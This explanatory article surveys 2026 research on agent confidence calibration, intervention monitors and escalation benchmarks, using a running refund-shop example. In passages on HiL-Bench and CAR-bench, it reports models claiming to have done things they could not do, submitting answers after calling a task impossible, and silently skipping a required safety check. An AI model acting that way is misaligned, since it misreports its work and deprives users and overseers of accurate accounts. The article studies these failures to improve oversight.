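The weakness is in step 5, which puts early and late checkpoints in the same bins. Suppose the refund shop processes 100 claims and reads the agent's confidence after step 3 and again after step 6. Fifty easy claims close before step 6, all correctly. Of the other 50, which continue, 20 succeed. The agent reports 60% every time. After step 3, this is 10 points too low, because 70 of the 100 claims will succeed. After step 6, it is 20 points too high, because only 20 of the remaining 50 will. When the two checkpoints are pooled, 90 of the 150 pairs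 have Y = 1, which is 60%, so TC-ECE is zero.

Lin and colleagues therefore add the signed gap at each step number, which is the average confidence minus the success rate among runs that reached that step. In the example, it is −10 points and then +20. They prefer it to the worst ECE at any one step because small groups produce large errors by chance. They simulated a forecaster that was perfectly calibrated at every step, using the structure of their first dataset, and its worst single-step error was typically 2.2 times its pooled error.

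The researchers also compare every confidence estimate with a simple statistical baseline that uses only the step number. The baseline must not use the run's final length, because length is strongly related to the outcome. In their first experiment, runs that finished in three steps succeeded 77% of the time, while runs that reached the six-step limit succeeded 13% of the time. To calculate error margins, the researchers resample whole runs, because checkpoints from the same run share an outcome, and refit any fitted model each time. If the confidence estimate can stop a run, an evaluator should switch that control off during the test. Otherwise, the estimate will determine which checkpoints exist.

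### Four models, up to 50 steps

The experiments used two tasks. In HotpotQA, the agent has at most six steps to answer a question that requires facts from several articles. Qwen2.5-32B and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted the same 300 questions. In ALFWorld, the agent has at most 50 steps, and Lin and colleagues analysed 512 runs by Qwen3.5-9B and 416 by Llama-3.1-8B. At every step, the agent reported the probability that the whole task would succeed.

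| Model and task | Success rate | TC-ECE | Early signed gap | Late signed gap | AUROC: agent's figure / step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | 0.125 | −10 points | +29 points | 0.59 / 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | 0.248 | +25 points | +61 points | higher / 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | 0.209 | −12 points | +42 points | 0.53 / 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | 0.650 | +30 points | +83 points | 0.29 / 0.77 |

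Stated confidence did not consistently rank runs better than the step number did. It was better for Gemini but clearly worse for both ALFWorld models. For Qwen2.5-32B, the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Llama tended to state higher confidence in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. Gemini solved more of the questions than Qwen2.5-32B but had twice the calibration error, so a more capable agent isn't necessarily a better judge of its own chances.

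All four models were heavily overconfident late in their runs, when a warning would matter most, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. Qwen2.5-32B shifted toward overconfidence at every step, from 17 points underconfident at the first to 32 points overconfident at the sixth. Its pooled score of 0.125 does not show this shift.

An agent can become overconfident late in a run even if its reported confidence never rises. The refund agent in the example above reported 60% throughout and became overconfident only because the remaining claims were harder. The same happens in ALFWorld, where successful runs finish early and failing ones continue towards the step limit. Reaching step 45 is therefore evidence that the run may fail, but these agents' reported confidence did not reflect this enough. A simple remedy would be to combine the reported confidence with the step number,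 although the experiments did not test this.

Recalibration helps less than the pooled score suggests. It replaces each reported confidence figure with the success rate observed for that figure in past runs. One such mapping cut the TC-ECE of Qwen2.5-32B to 0.028 but left its calibration gaps late in the run almost unchanged. For Llama, it brought TC-ECE below 0.001 by turning nearly every figure into the overall success rate, so the recalibrated figures predicted which runs would fail no better than chance (AUROC 0.498).

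The ALFWorld runs also left little time for a useful warning. In runs with a mistake, the first mistake came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama. At that step, both models reported over 84% confidence in the action. The agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake in about six out of ten of these runs, but only 8% to 10% of all runs with a mistake succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the steps the agent used to undo the damage.

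All the long runs come from small open-weight models in one simulated household, and Gemini's runs averaged under three steps. The experiments are good evidence that pooling can hide a large error, but a company can't use them to estimate how overconfident a current leading model would be at step 50.

### Probabilities inside the model

An evaluator does not have to ask the agent for a figure. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, and low or widely spread probabilities can signal doubt. Oh and colleagues use this idea to write the uncertainty U of a whole run as a sum over its turns. With the bar read as "given", the sum is

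U(run) = U(start) + Σ_i [ U(action i | everything before it) + U(observation i | action i and the state of the environment) ]

The first term covers the task and the user's opening request. Each later turn adds uncertainty about what the agent will do and about what the user or tool will send back. A model prompted once has only the request and one answer, so most earlier methods measure only one term of this sum.

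The observation terms are hard to estimate because the agent's probabilities describe the text it would write, not what a customer would say or a database would return. Oh and colleagues checked this on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which another LLM plays the customer. The agent's probabilities for the customer's messages differed markedly from those of the LLM that wrote them.

They then averaged three measures of the agent's uncertainty over each run: the negative log-probability of its tokens, the spread of its token probabilities (entropy), and its stated confidence. They tested GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on retail and telecom tasks. AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, with many results close to chance and the highest from GPT-4.1's stated confidence on telecom tasks. Kimi-K2.5 succeeded on 96.5% of telecom tasks, so there were few failures to predict.

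Averaging may be part of the problem. An agent that starts out uncertain and asks the right question should end the run less uncertain, but the average still includes the early turns. Spread-out probabilities can also be harmless. If the refund agent could equally well open the order or the policy first, its next action is uncertain, but neither choice is a mistake. In the telecom runs, uncertainty even fell more sharply towards the end in the failing group than in the successful group.

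*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested when such signals become informative. Five open-weight models answered research questions from three benchmarks, with up to 80 tool calls per run. Stated confidence at the final step had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, no signal exceeded 0.60, and at 90% all were still below 0.70. A classifier trained on five signals combined did no better than stated confidence.

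They attribute the weak early signals to changes of direction. In 87% of runs on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, the agent abandoned its line of search at least once. Before the last such change, confidence barely correlated with the final result (below 0.15). Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. An agent that reported 70% confidence at step 2 may have fairly assessed an approach that it dropped at step 3.

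The AUROC of 0.85 is compatible with the late overconfidence in Lin and colleagues' experiments, because AUROC would be just as high if every confidence figure were 30 points too high. The signal became strong only when the agent had an answer to assess. For research tasks, Li and colleagues recommend letting the run finish and starting again if the final confidence is low, which worked better in their tests than interrupting. The refund shop could let the run continue up to the recommendation, but it must decide whether to start again before the payment goes out.

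Training might produce earlier warnings. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that scores an agent's confidence at each step against the final outcome and rewards the agent most for reporting an honest probability. The method turned a weak agent's confidence into a reliable early signal in several environments, so training can correct at least some of the failures of untrained confidence.

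### Confidence from features of the whole run

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, leave the agent as it is and train a separate model on its record. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, starts with the token probabilities from every step and calculates 48 features of four kinds:

- how confidence changes from step to step, including sudden drops;
- how stable it is within a step;
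- its values at the first and last steps;
- the shape of the run, such as the number of steps and their length.

A logistic regression then gives each feature a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability of success. One version sets many weights to zero. The researchers chose a simple model because labelled runs are expensive, and with 100 to 400 of them the model was more accurate and stable than neural networks.

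On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the simpler version had an ECE of 0.068, compared with 0.121 for the agent's stated confidence. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, ECE fell from 0.454 to 0.102 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.71. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, ECE fell from 0.656 to 0.031, but AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. Most of that drop in ECE probably came from learning that the agents usually fail on such questions, which is useful but doesn't help identify the few right answers.

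The weights do not always transfer to new tasks. A calibrator trained on SimpleQA did slightly better on HotpotQA than one trained on HotpotQA (an ECE of 0.070 against 0.082), but on GPQA it did three times worse than one trained on GPQA. A calibrator trained on multiple-choice questions had an ECE of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam. One likely reason is a change in the success rate. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that such a change also alters the relation between a predicted probability and the actual outcome. Training on seven datasets together helped. On GAIA, an unseen set of tasks for general assistants, the combined calibrator had an ECE of 0.118, better than the 0.142 from training on GAIA, though it ranked runs less well.

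For the refund shop, the method has two drawbacks. It needs token probabilities, which many leading models don't provide. It also uses the complete run, so to get a confidence estimate before payment, the shop would have to train the method on runs that end at the recommendation. If the shop has a few hundred labelled claims, the method still seems more worthwhile than asking the agent how sure it is. The shop would need to repeat the calibration whenever the model or the mix of claims changed.

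### Whether stepping in would help

Suppose the shop has an accurate risk figure, and two claims each have a 40% chance of a wrong payment. On the first, the policy page doesn't state the limit, but the officer knows what it is. On the second, the customer's photograph is blurred, and the officer can't make it out any better than the agent can. Only the first claim is worth her time, even though the risk is the same for both.

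Lin and colleagues express the difference as the intervention advantage, a quantity they take from Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*. For an intervention i at history h_t, with U as the value of the final result,

A_i(h_t) = E[U | intervene, h_t] − E[U | continue, h_t]

Suppose a wrong payment costs the shop $50 and asking the officer a question costs $4 of her time. If her answer cuts the risk on the first claim from 40% to 5%, it saves 0.35 × $50 = $17.50, so the advantage of asking is $13.50 after subtracting the $4. On the second claim her answer changes nothing, so the advantage is −$4. A rule that refers every claim above some level of risk must treat the two claims alike. That rule, and therefore the cost threshold for escalation, is right only when the benefit of stepping in rises with the risk.

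To measure the advantage, Zhang and colleagues replayed ALFWorld runs to a given point, then separately let the agent continue, handed the task to an expert program, and quit, and compared the outcomes. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%. The two kinds of state were mixed along the whole range of risk, so no risk threshold could separate them.

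They then trained two otherwise identical monitors, one to predict failure and one to predict the value of the expert's help. The average loss compared with the best available choice was 0.51 for the failure monitor and 0.09 for the value monitor. Recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions based on it. Recalibration changes the states' scores but keeps the states in the same order, so a threshold can only divide them in the same ways as before.

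The benefit held in a test on 300 new tasks, in which GPT-5.4 could take over from a much smaller model. A controller triggered by predicted failure handed over 48% of tasks, and 37% succeeded. A controller trained on the results of intervention handed over 35%, and 45% succeeded. Both controllers could also quit a task, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from quitting at better moments. On two sets of reasoning questions, where the intervention was the same model checking its own answer, the advantage over failure prediction was small. A monitor's usefulness therefore depends on who or what steps in, and none of these tests used a person.

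Stepping in can also spoil a run that was going well. In Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, a small critic model predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted one, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA this reduced the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, by about 26 points, while another, GLM-4.7, was barely affected. If p is the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins, then

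change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

Intervention helps only when p is greater than d / (r + d). In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B had r of about 12% and d of about 56%, so the threshold was 82%. The agent failed on 89% of tasks, so the formula implied a small gain. The gain in a test on 202 tasks was 2.8 points. The estimate of d was rough because only about five of the 50 pilot tasks succeeded in each pass without intervention. The same intervention would have lowered the success rate of an agent that failed half the time.

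The refund shop can't replay a real claim to see what would have happened under the other choice. It could instead send a random tenth of its claims to the officer, regardless of the agent's confidence, and compare the results with those of similar claims that went ahead without her. The shop would then know which kinds of claim her answers improve, and could decide which ones the agent should bring to her.

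## Measuring when an agent asks or hands over a decision

Even if the refund shop knows which claims the payments officer's answers improve, the agent still has to bring those claims to her. It can fail in two ways. It may not notice that the policy page leaves the limit for coffee machines blank, or it may notice the gap but misjudge whether an answer is worth the officer's time. A question costs $4, so guessing can be sensible for a $10 milk jug, where a wrong guess costs at most $10, but it rarely is for a $900 oven.

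The remedies differ too. An agent that overlooks gaps may need different training or a different scaffold, while one that misjudges the stakes may only need to be told how serious a mistake would be. HiL-Bench measures whether an agent notices gaps that only a person can fill. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measures how models weigh a possible error against the downside of handing over the decision. Neither test covers consent. If the shop's rules require the officer's approval, the agent must request it even when it is certain of the amount.

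### Gaps that appear during the work

Trinh and colleagues built HiL-Bench by damaging tasks that leading models could already solve. They took 150 programming tasks and 150 database questions from two existing benchmarks, and human annotators put three to five blockers into each. The 300 tasks contain 1,131 blockers of three types:

- Missing information (42%). A question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor racing, and nothing defines "quick".
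- Ambiguous requests (36%). A filter for countries in the Middle East could include different countries for different users.
- Contradictions (22%). A question asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

An agent should not be able to guess or search its way past a blocker. The annotators therefore rejected any gap that an experienced developer would fill with a common default, such as three retries, and stored the answers where the agent could not reach them. Each model then attempted the tasks under three conditions: with the damaged task and nobody to ask, with all the missing answers provided at the start, and with the damaged task and a tool for asking a simulated person questions. A model that succeeds with full information but fails with the question tool can do the task, so it must be failing to find the gaps, ask about them or use the answers.

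The simulated person is another model, Llama-3.3-70B. It compares each question with the list of blockers and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". Measured against human labels, its decisions had 97% precision and 91% recall, so it rejected about one valid question in eleven. It also rejects questions it classifies as too broad, and if a question covers two blockers, it answers only one.

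Agents can't detect most of the blockers until they start work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers when it could inspect the database and run queries, but only 11% when it had just the task description and the question tool. The detection rate fell least for contradictions, since the conflict is often in the task's own wording. This is a strong argument against relying on an opening round of questions, which would miss the blank coffee machine limit just as a plan review would.

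### Combining precision and recall

Trinh and colleagues summarize an agent's questions with Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of their precision and recall:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so an agent can't get a high Ask-F1 by asking about everything. If an agent asks 50 questions on a task with five blockers, and four of the questions each resolve a different blocker, recall is 4/5, or 80%, and precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%, whereas an ordinary average would be 44%.

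The formula also fixes a trade-off between missed blockers and wasted questions that may not suit the shop. In the earlier batch of ten blockers, one agent asked eight questions and settled six blockers, while another asked 40 and settled nine. Their Ask-F1 scores are 67% and 36%. Suppose each question costs the shop $4 and each unsettled blocker leads to a wrong payment that costs $50. The first agent then costs $232 ($32 for questions and $200 for wrong payments), and the second costs $210 ($160 and $50), so the agent with the much lower score is cheaper. If a wrong payment cost $30 instead, the first agent would be cheaper, at $152 against $190. A buyer therefore needs precision and recall reported separately, so that it can apply its own prices.

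### The gap in the first results

The paper's main results cover four models from early 2026. A task counts as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeds (pass@3).

| Model and domain | Completed, full information | Completed, question tool | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
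| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

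Every model lost at least 51 percentage points when it had to find the gaps itself. Part of that drop occurs because a task fails if even one blocker remains. Suppose an agent has a 61% chance of finding each blocker, independently of the others. It finds all four blockers of a typical database task in about 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts on about 36% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 39%. With only one blocker per task, the same agent would score much higher. The recall column is therefore a better measure of how well an agent notices blockers than the completion rate.

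Completion rate and Ask-F1 can also rank models differently. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest completion rate of the four models but the lowest Ask-F1. It asked the most questions, 4.7 per task, and many of them did not address a blocker. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about one question per database task. Each of these tasks had roughly four blockers, so it could have found at most about a quarter of them.

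The researchers had an LLM classify more than 3,600 failed runs by how the model failed. The GPT models mostly failed by acting on wrong beliefs. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" to answer a question about stable economic conditions, even though the business information supplied with the database stated that the column did not exist. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked many questions on database tasks (6.6 per task), but they were too broad. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that a task was impossible and submitted an answer anyway.

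The evidence for these profiles is uneven. The quoted figure of 45% for Claude means that it recognized it was stuck in 9 of 20 "alignment" failures, which are runs in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. Those runs come from the condition in which it had nobody to ask. With the question tool available, the figure was 8 of 20, so the behaviour persisted, but the sample is very small. The classifier's labels were consistent across repeated runs (a kappa of 0.93), but people checked only random subsets of them, so their accuracy is less certain.

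### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a run, it earned up to one more point depending on the share of blockers it had asked about. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the work, reports that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks, and that completion also rose. A model trained on only one of these task types also improved on the other.

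The reward implies a threshold for when the agent should ask a question, although the researchers don't describe it that way. A question with probability p of hitting a blocker has an expected immediate reward of 0.3p − 0.1(1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds 25%. The final bonus lowers this threshold further. A company that trained its own agent this way would be choosing how often the agent interrupts people, so it should base the reward values on its own costs.

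The researchers conclude from the transfer between domains that the model learned a general ability to detect doubt it could not resolve alone. The result is consistent with that, and precision improved along with recall, so the model didn't merely ask more. But every HiL-Bench task contains at least three blockers, so a habit of looking for several undefined terms and asking about each would raise scores in both domains. The benchmark has no fully specified tasks, where the right number of questions is zero, and only 30 test tasks per domain. I would want to see how the trained model handles ordinary, fully specified tasks before concluding that it had learned judgment.

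### Newer models and their scaffolds

Models have improved a great deal since April. In early December 2026, Trinh and colleagues' public ranking for HiL-Bench listed Muse Wonder at 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77%, Grok 4.7 at 76% and GPT-6 Astra at 65%, with error margins of four to five points. These figures appear to be completion rates, since those for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 match their pass@3 in the paper. Some older models score higher on the ranking than in the paper (Claude Opus 4.6 has 38% instead of 24%), so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable. But a difference of about 15 points can't explain a rise from 24% to 80%.

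A task fails if even one blocker remains, so a model that completes 80% of tasks must be finding most of the blockers. The claim that no leading model can tell when to ask is therefore out of date. The ranking does not include the number of needless questions the newer models asked, which matters as much to the officer.

The scaffold also has a large effect on scores. Those above come from one scaffold, SWE-agent. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tasks in commercial coding scaffolds. GPT-5.5 completed 7% of tasks in OpenAI's Codex with default settings, and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 3% in Claude Code. Some scaffolds discouraged or prevented questions once the agent had moved from planning to writing code, which is when agents discover most blockers.

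The researchers next added a second question tool and various instructions about asking. Telling the agent that it "MUST ask" and would otherwise fail helped raise Codex from 7% to 53%, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code reached only 12% with the same command and 15% with its best set of instructions. It responded better to a rule against inferring answers from existing code.

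These instructions suit a test in which every task hides several facts the agent cannot guess. In the refund shop, an agent banned from making inferences would ask the officer questions whose answers are already in the file. The experiment still shows that the same model can ask ten times as often under different instructions, so a comparison of how well models ask is incomplete unless it states the instructions they were given.

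### When the agent should not ask

In HiL-Bench, a needless question lowers an agent's Ask-F1 but doesn't stop it from completing the task. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) includes tasks that an agent fails if it asks unnecessarily. The benchmark simulates a car's voice assistant with 58 tools and 19 rules, and an LLM plays the driver. Besides 100 ordinary tasks, it has two kinds that test how the assistant handles uncertainty.

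In 50 tasks, the request is ambiguous. For example, the driver wants to go to Paris and several routes exist. The assistant should check the car's stored preferences and choose the fastest route if they show that she always takes it. Otherwise, it should ask her. The assistant fails the task if it acts too early or asks her for information the system already has.

In the other 90 tasks, the researchers removed a tool, a setting or a piece of data, which made the request impossible. The assistant passes only if it admits that it can't do what the driver wants. HiL-Bench has no equivalent tasks, because its simulated person can always supply the answer.

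Each model attempted every task three times. The table compares the share it solved at least once with the share it solved every time.

| Model | Ordinary tasks: once / always | Ambiguous requests: once / always | Impossible requests: once / always |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% / 80% | 68% / 46% | 71% / 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% / 61% | 70% / 42% | 81% / 57% |
| GPT-5 | 88% / 66% | 68% / 36% | 82% / 60% |
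| GPT-4.1 | 69% / 57% | 46% / 22% | 45% / 31% |

GPT-5 handled 36% of the ambiguous requests correctly on every run, 32% on no run, and the remaining 32% on some runs but not others. An evaluator who ran each task once could not tell the last group from the other two. HiL-Bench's completion figure requires only one success in three runs, and a figure like that counts all the variable tasks as passes. The refund shop pays each claim once, so the second number in each cell should matter more to it.

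The researchers read a sample of failures by hand. On the ambiguous requests, about 90% of GPT-5's failures came from acting before it had the information it needed. On the impossible ones, GPT-4.1 often claimed to have done things it could not do, while GPT-5 more often failed to mention a step it had skipped. For example, the rules required checking the weather before opening the sunroof. If GPT-5 could not do this, it might open the roof anyway without mentioning that it had skipped the check. A driver would find this omission hard to catch because the roof opens as requested.

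Over five trials of GPT-5, errors by the simulated driver alone spoiled 4 of the 50 ambiguous tasks. With so few tasks, this is enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores. The models in the table are all old now, so their scores matter less than the distinction between succeeding once and succeeding reliably.

A question about missing information can still waste a person's time if the answer would not change the decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) tested this with 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. An operator holds facts that the agent lacks, and optimization software determines which of them would change the best plan. Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of similarly worded facts that did not, so their questions only slightly favored the facts that mattered. In the refund shop,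 the blank limit matters for a $180 machine, but it would not matter for a $20 one if every limit in the policy were at least $50.

The simulated person in HiL-Bench always knows the answer and gives it exactly. In Zhou's work, real participants responding to an incorrect plan left out the fact needed to correct it in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for a simulated user. HiL-Bench can therefore show whether an agent notices that information is missing, but an agent that does well on it may still need to learn to ask a follow-up question.

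### How sure is sure enough?

An agent that has noticed a doubt still has to decide whether to act on its best guess. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju model this as a choice between two costs. Let p be the probability that the agent's decision is right, c_w the cost of a wrong action and c_l the cost of the person's labour if the agent hands over. A right action costs nothing. Then

expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × c_w

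cost of handing over = c_l

The agent should hand over when c_l is less than (1 − p) × c_w. Dividing by c_w and rearranging gives the condition p < τ*, where

τ* = 1 − c_l / c_w

If a wrong action costs four times as much as handing over, τ* = 1 − 1/4, or 75%. An agent that is 70% sure should hand over, because acting has an expected cost of 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 times the person's labour. At 80% it should act, because the figure falls to 0.8. For the refund shop, with $4 for the officer's time and $50 for a wrong payment, τ* is 92%. A higher threshold means more escalation. (The paper's introduction describes this the other way round, but its formal definition and results follow the usage here.)

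An agent's bias shifts the threshold it applies in practice. If it overestimates its chance of being right by 10 percentage points and follows the 75% rule, it will act when its real chance is only 65%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost grows with the size of the bias, whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident.

The formula assumes that the person is always right. This is true by definition in the paper's experiments, which count whatever a person decided in the recorded data as the correct answer. If the officer is right with probability q, handing over has an expected cost of c_l + (1 − q) × c_w, and the threshold falls to q − c_l / c_w. With an officer who is right 95% of the time, the shop's threshold would be 87% instead of 92%. On the claim with the blurred photograph, the officer is no more likely to be right than the agent, so q equals p and asking never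 lowers the expected cost.

### Recovering a threshold from behaviour

A model doesn't come with a stated threshold, and asking for one might produce a number that it doesn't follow. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju instead inferred it from what eight models did. They used records of human decisions in four areas: whether a hotel guest cancelled, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers found a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. Their method works like this:

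1. Show the model a case along with a hint about how predictable such cases are. One hint reports that a simple statistical model found 91% approval for applicants with a credit score above 700.
2. Ask for a prediction.
3. Show the model its own prediction and ask whether to act on it or hand over to a person.
4. Repeat this for groups of cases with different accuracy levels, and plot the share of cases handed over against accuracy. This is the escalation curve.
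5. Fit a straight line and find the accuracy at which the model hands over half the cases. That accuracy is its implicit threshold.

Nobody told the models what errors or handovers cost in this part of the study, so no threshold was wrong in itself. But each one can be turned into the cost ratio for which it would be right, by solving the formula for c_w / c_l:

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error that would justify it |
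|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 times the cost of handing over |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 times |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% means that the fitted line stays above one half even for perfect accuracy, so the model would hand over most decisions that it was certain to get right. Neither size nor family predicted the threshold. The larger of the two Qwen models had a higher threshold than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini had a far lower threshold than the smaller GPT-5-nano. If the refund shop replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same instructions, it could see a sharp fall in questions to the officer and mistake this for progress.

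Several curves did not fall steadily as accuracy rose, so fitting a straight line gives those models a threshold that doesn't really match their behaviour. The values over 100% are extrapolations. I would trust the broad split between bold and cautious models more than a difference of five points.

The researchers also used these curves to estimate each model's confidence in itself. They removed the hint and recorded how often the model handed over the decision. If a model did so in 40% of cases, and its curve shows 40% where accuracy is 85%, they conclude that it behaves as if it expected to be right 85% of the time. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%).

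Averages can conceal these errors. GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy averaged 80%, close to its true average of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 percentage points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. Confidence also did not predict caution. Mixtral 8x7B's behavior implied an expected accuracy of 97%, yet it had one of the highest thresholds.

This indirect estimate assumes that removing the hint changes only the model's belief about its own accuracy, but the model might also hand over more often simply because it has less information. Comparing the estimate with the model's stated confidence on the same cases would show how far the two agree.

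### Telling the model what an error costs

The researchers then told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. They counted a choice as correct if the model answered when accuracy for that group of cases was above 75%, or escalated when it was below. Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly in 62% of cases without this information or extended reasoning, 64% with the information alone, 62% with extended reasoning alone and 79% with both. GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 76% with the information alone, 73% with more reasoning alone and 87% with both.

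A sentence about costs is easy to add and seems well worth including for a reasoning model. But the remaining errors are considerable for such a simple rule, since random guessing would be right half the time. The runs with extended reasoning also used only 50 cases per condition instead of 250.

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples was much more effective. The examples showed how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The fine-tuned model chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases, including every case about films, a subject not covered in the fine-tuning examples.

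The model learned to do a calculation. Without the hint, its score fell to about 84% on the two datasets tested. It kept following the template and made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. At the 4-to-1 cost ratio, where the exact figure matters most, it was right in only 48% to 68% of cases. No one gives the refund agent a reliable figure for its chance of being right, so the shop would still have to estimate one, which is the harder problem.

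The experiment also leaves out most of the ways an agent can involve a person. Each case is a single yes-or-no decision, and the model can only act or hand over the decision. It can't look something up, ask one question and carry on, or propose part payment. The costs are fixed, although a fifth question in one morning may burden the officer more than the first. Because scoring is by group, a model loses a mark when it correctly recognizes an easy case within a difficult group and acts on it. These choices make the threshold measurable, but they leave unknown whether a model keeps the same threshold in the middle of a long task.

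### Escalation as a stopping problem

During a run, the agent can act, ask, or take another step and decide afterwards. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats escalation as an optimal-stopping problem, which means deciding when to stop gathering evidence and commit. In its model, a junior agent works for up to T steps and can hand over to a senior agent at any of them. The junior's belief B_t is its estimated probability, after step t, that its finished answer will be right. B_t serves the same purpose as the running estimate R̂(h_t) used to measure confidence over a whole run.

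Start with a short-sighted version, in which the agent either hands over now or finishes alone. Let κ be the cost of each further step, γ the cost of handing over, L the cost of a wrong answer and q the chance that the senior is right. Finishing costs (T − t)κ + (1 − B_t)L, and handing over costs γ + (1 − q)L. The agent should therefore hand over when

B_t < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

At the last step the final term is zero, so the formula reduces to the threshold for a fallible officer, with γ and L in place of c_l and c_w. In the refund shop, with q = 95%, γ = $4 and L = $50, this threshold is 87%. If ten steps remain at 10 cents each, it rises two points to 89%, because finishing alone also means paying for those steps.

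The short-sighted rule leaves out the value of waiting. Suppose the agent is 60% sure of the right payment, and one more search costs 10 cents and will leave it either 95% or 25% sure, with equal chances. Its average belief stays at 60%. Asking the officer now has an expected cost of $4 + 0.05 × $50 = $6.50. If the agent searches first, half the time it can pay at an expected cost of 0.05 × $50 = $2.50, and half the time it asks the officer at $6.50. Including the search, the expected cost is $4.60. The agent should therefore search, even though 60% is far below the short-sighted threshold.

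To find the best rule for a whole run, Shaikh works backwards from the last step. At each earlier one, he compares the cost of handing over with the cost of one more step plus the expected cost of behaving well afterwards. Writing V_t(b) for the lowest expected cost from step t onwards with belief b, this is

V_t(b) = min { γ + (1 − q)L, κ + E[V_{t+1}(B_{t+1}) | B_t = b] }

He proves that the best policy is still a threshold on the belief, but the threshold changes from step to step. The proof assumes that signals at different steps are independent given the final outcome. He acknowledges that real runs violate this assumption.

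In a simulation where each step had a low cost, the best threshold stayed between 2% and 8% for almost the whole run, then jumped to 75% at the end. The policy using this threshold escalated 40% of cases and got 96.0% right. The short-sighted rule escalated 68%, mostly at the first step, and got 93.4% right at a higher cost. However, one well-chosen constant threshold did nearly as well as the best policy, with 95.8% right at the same cost. The shop might gain little from the full calculation if it can tune a single threshold on past claims.

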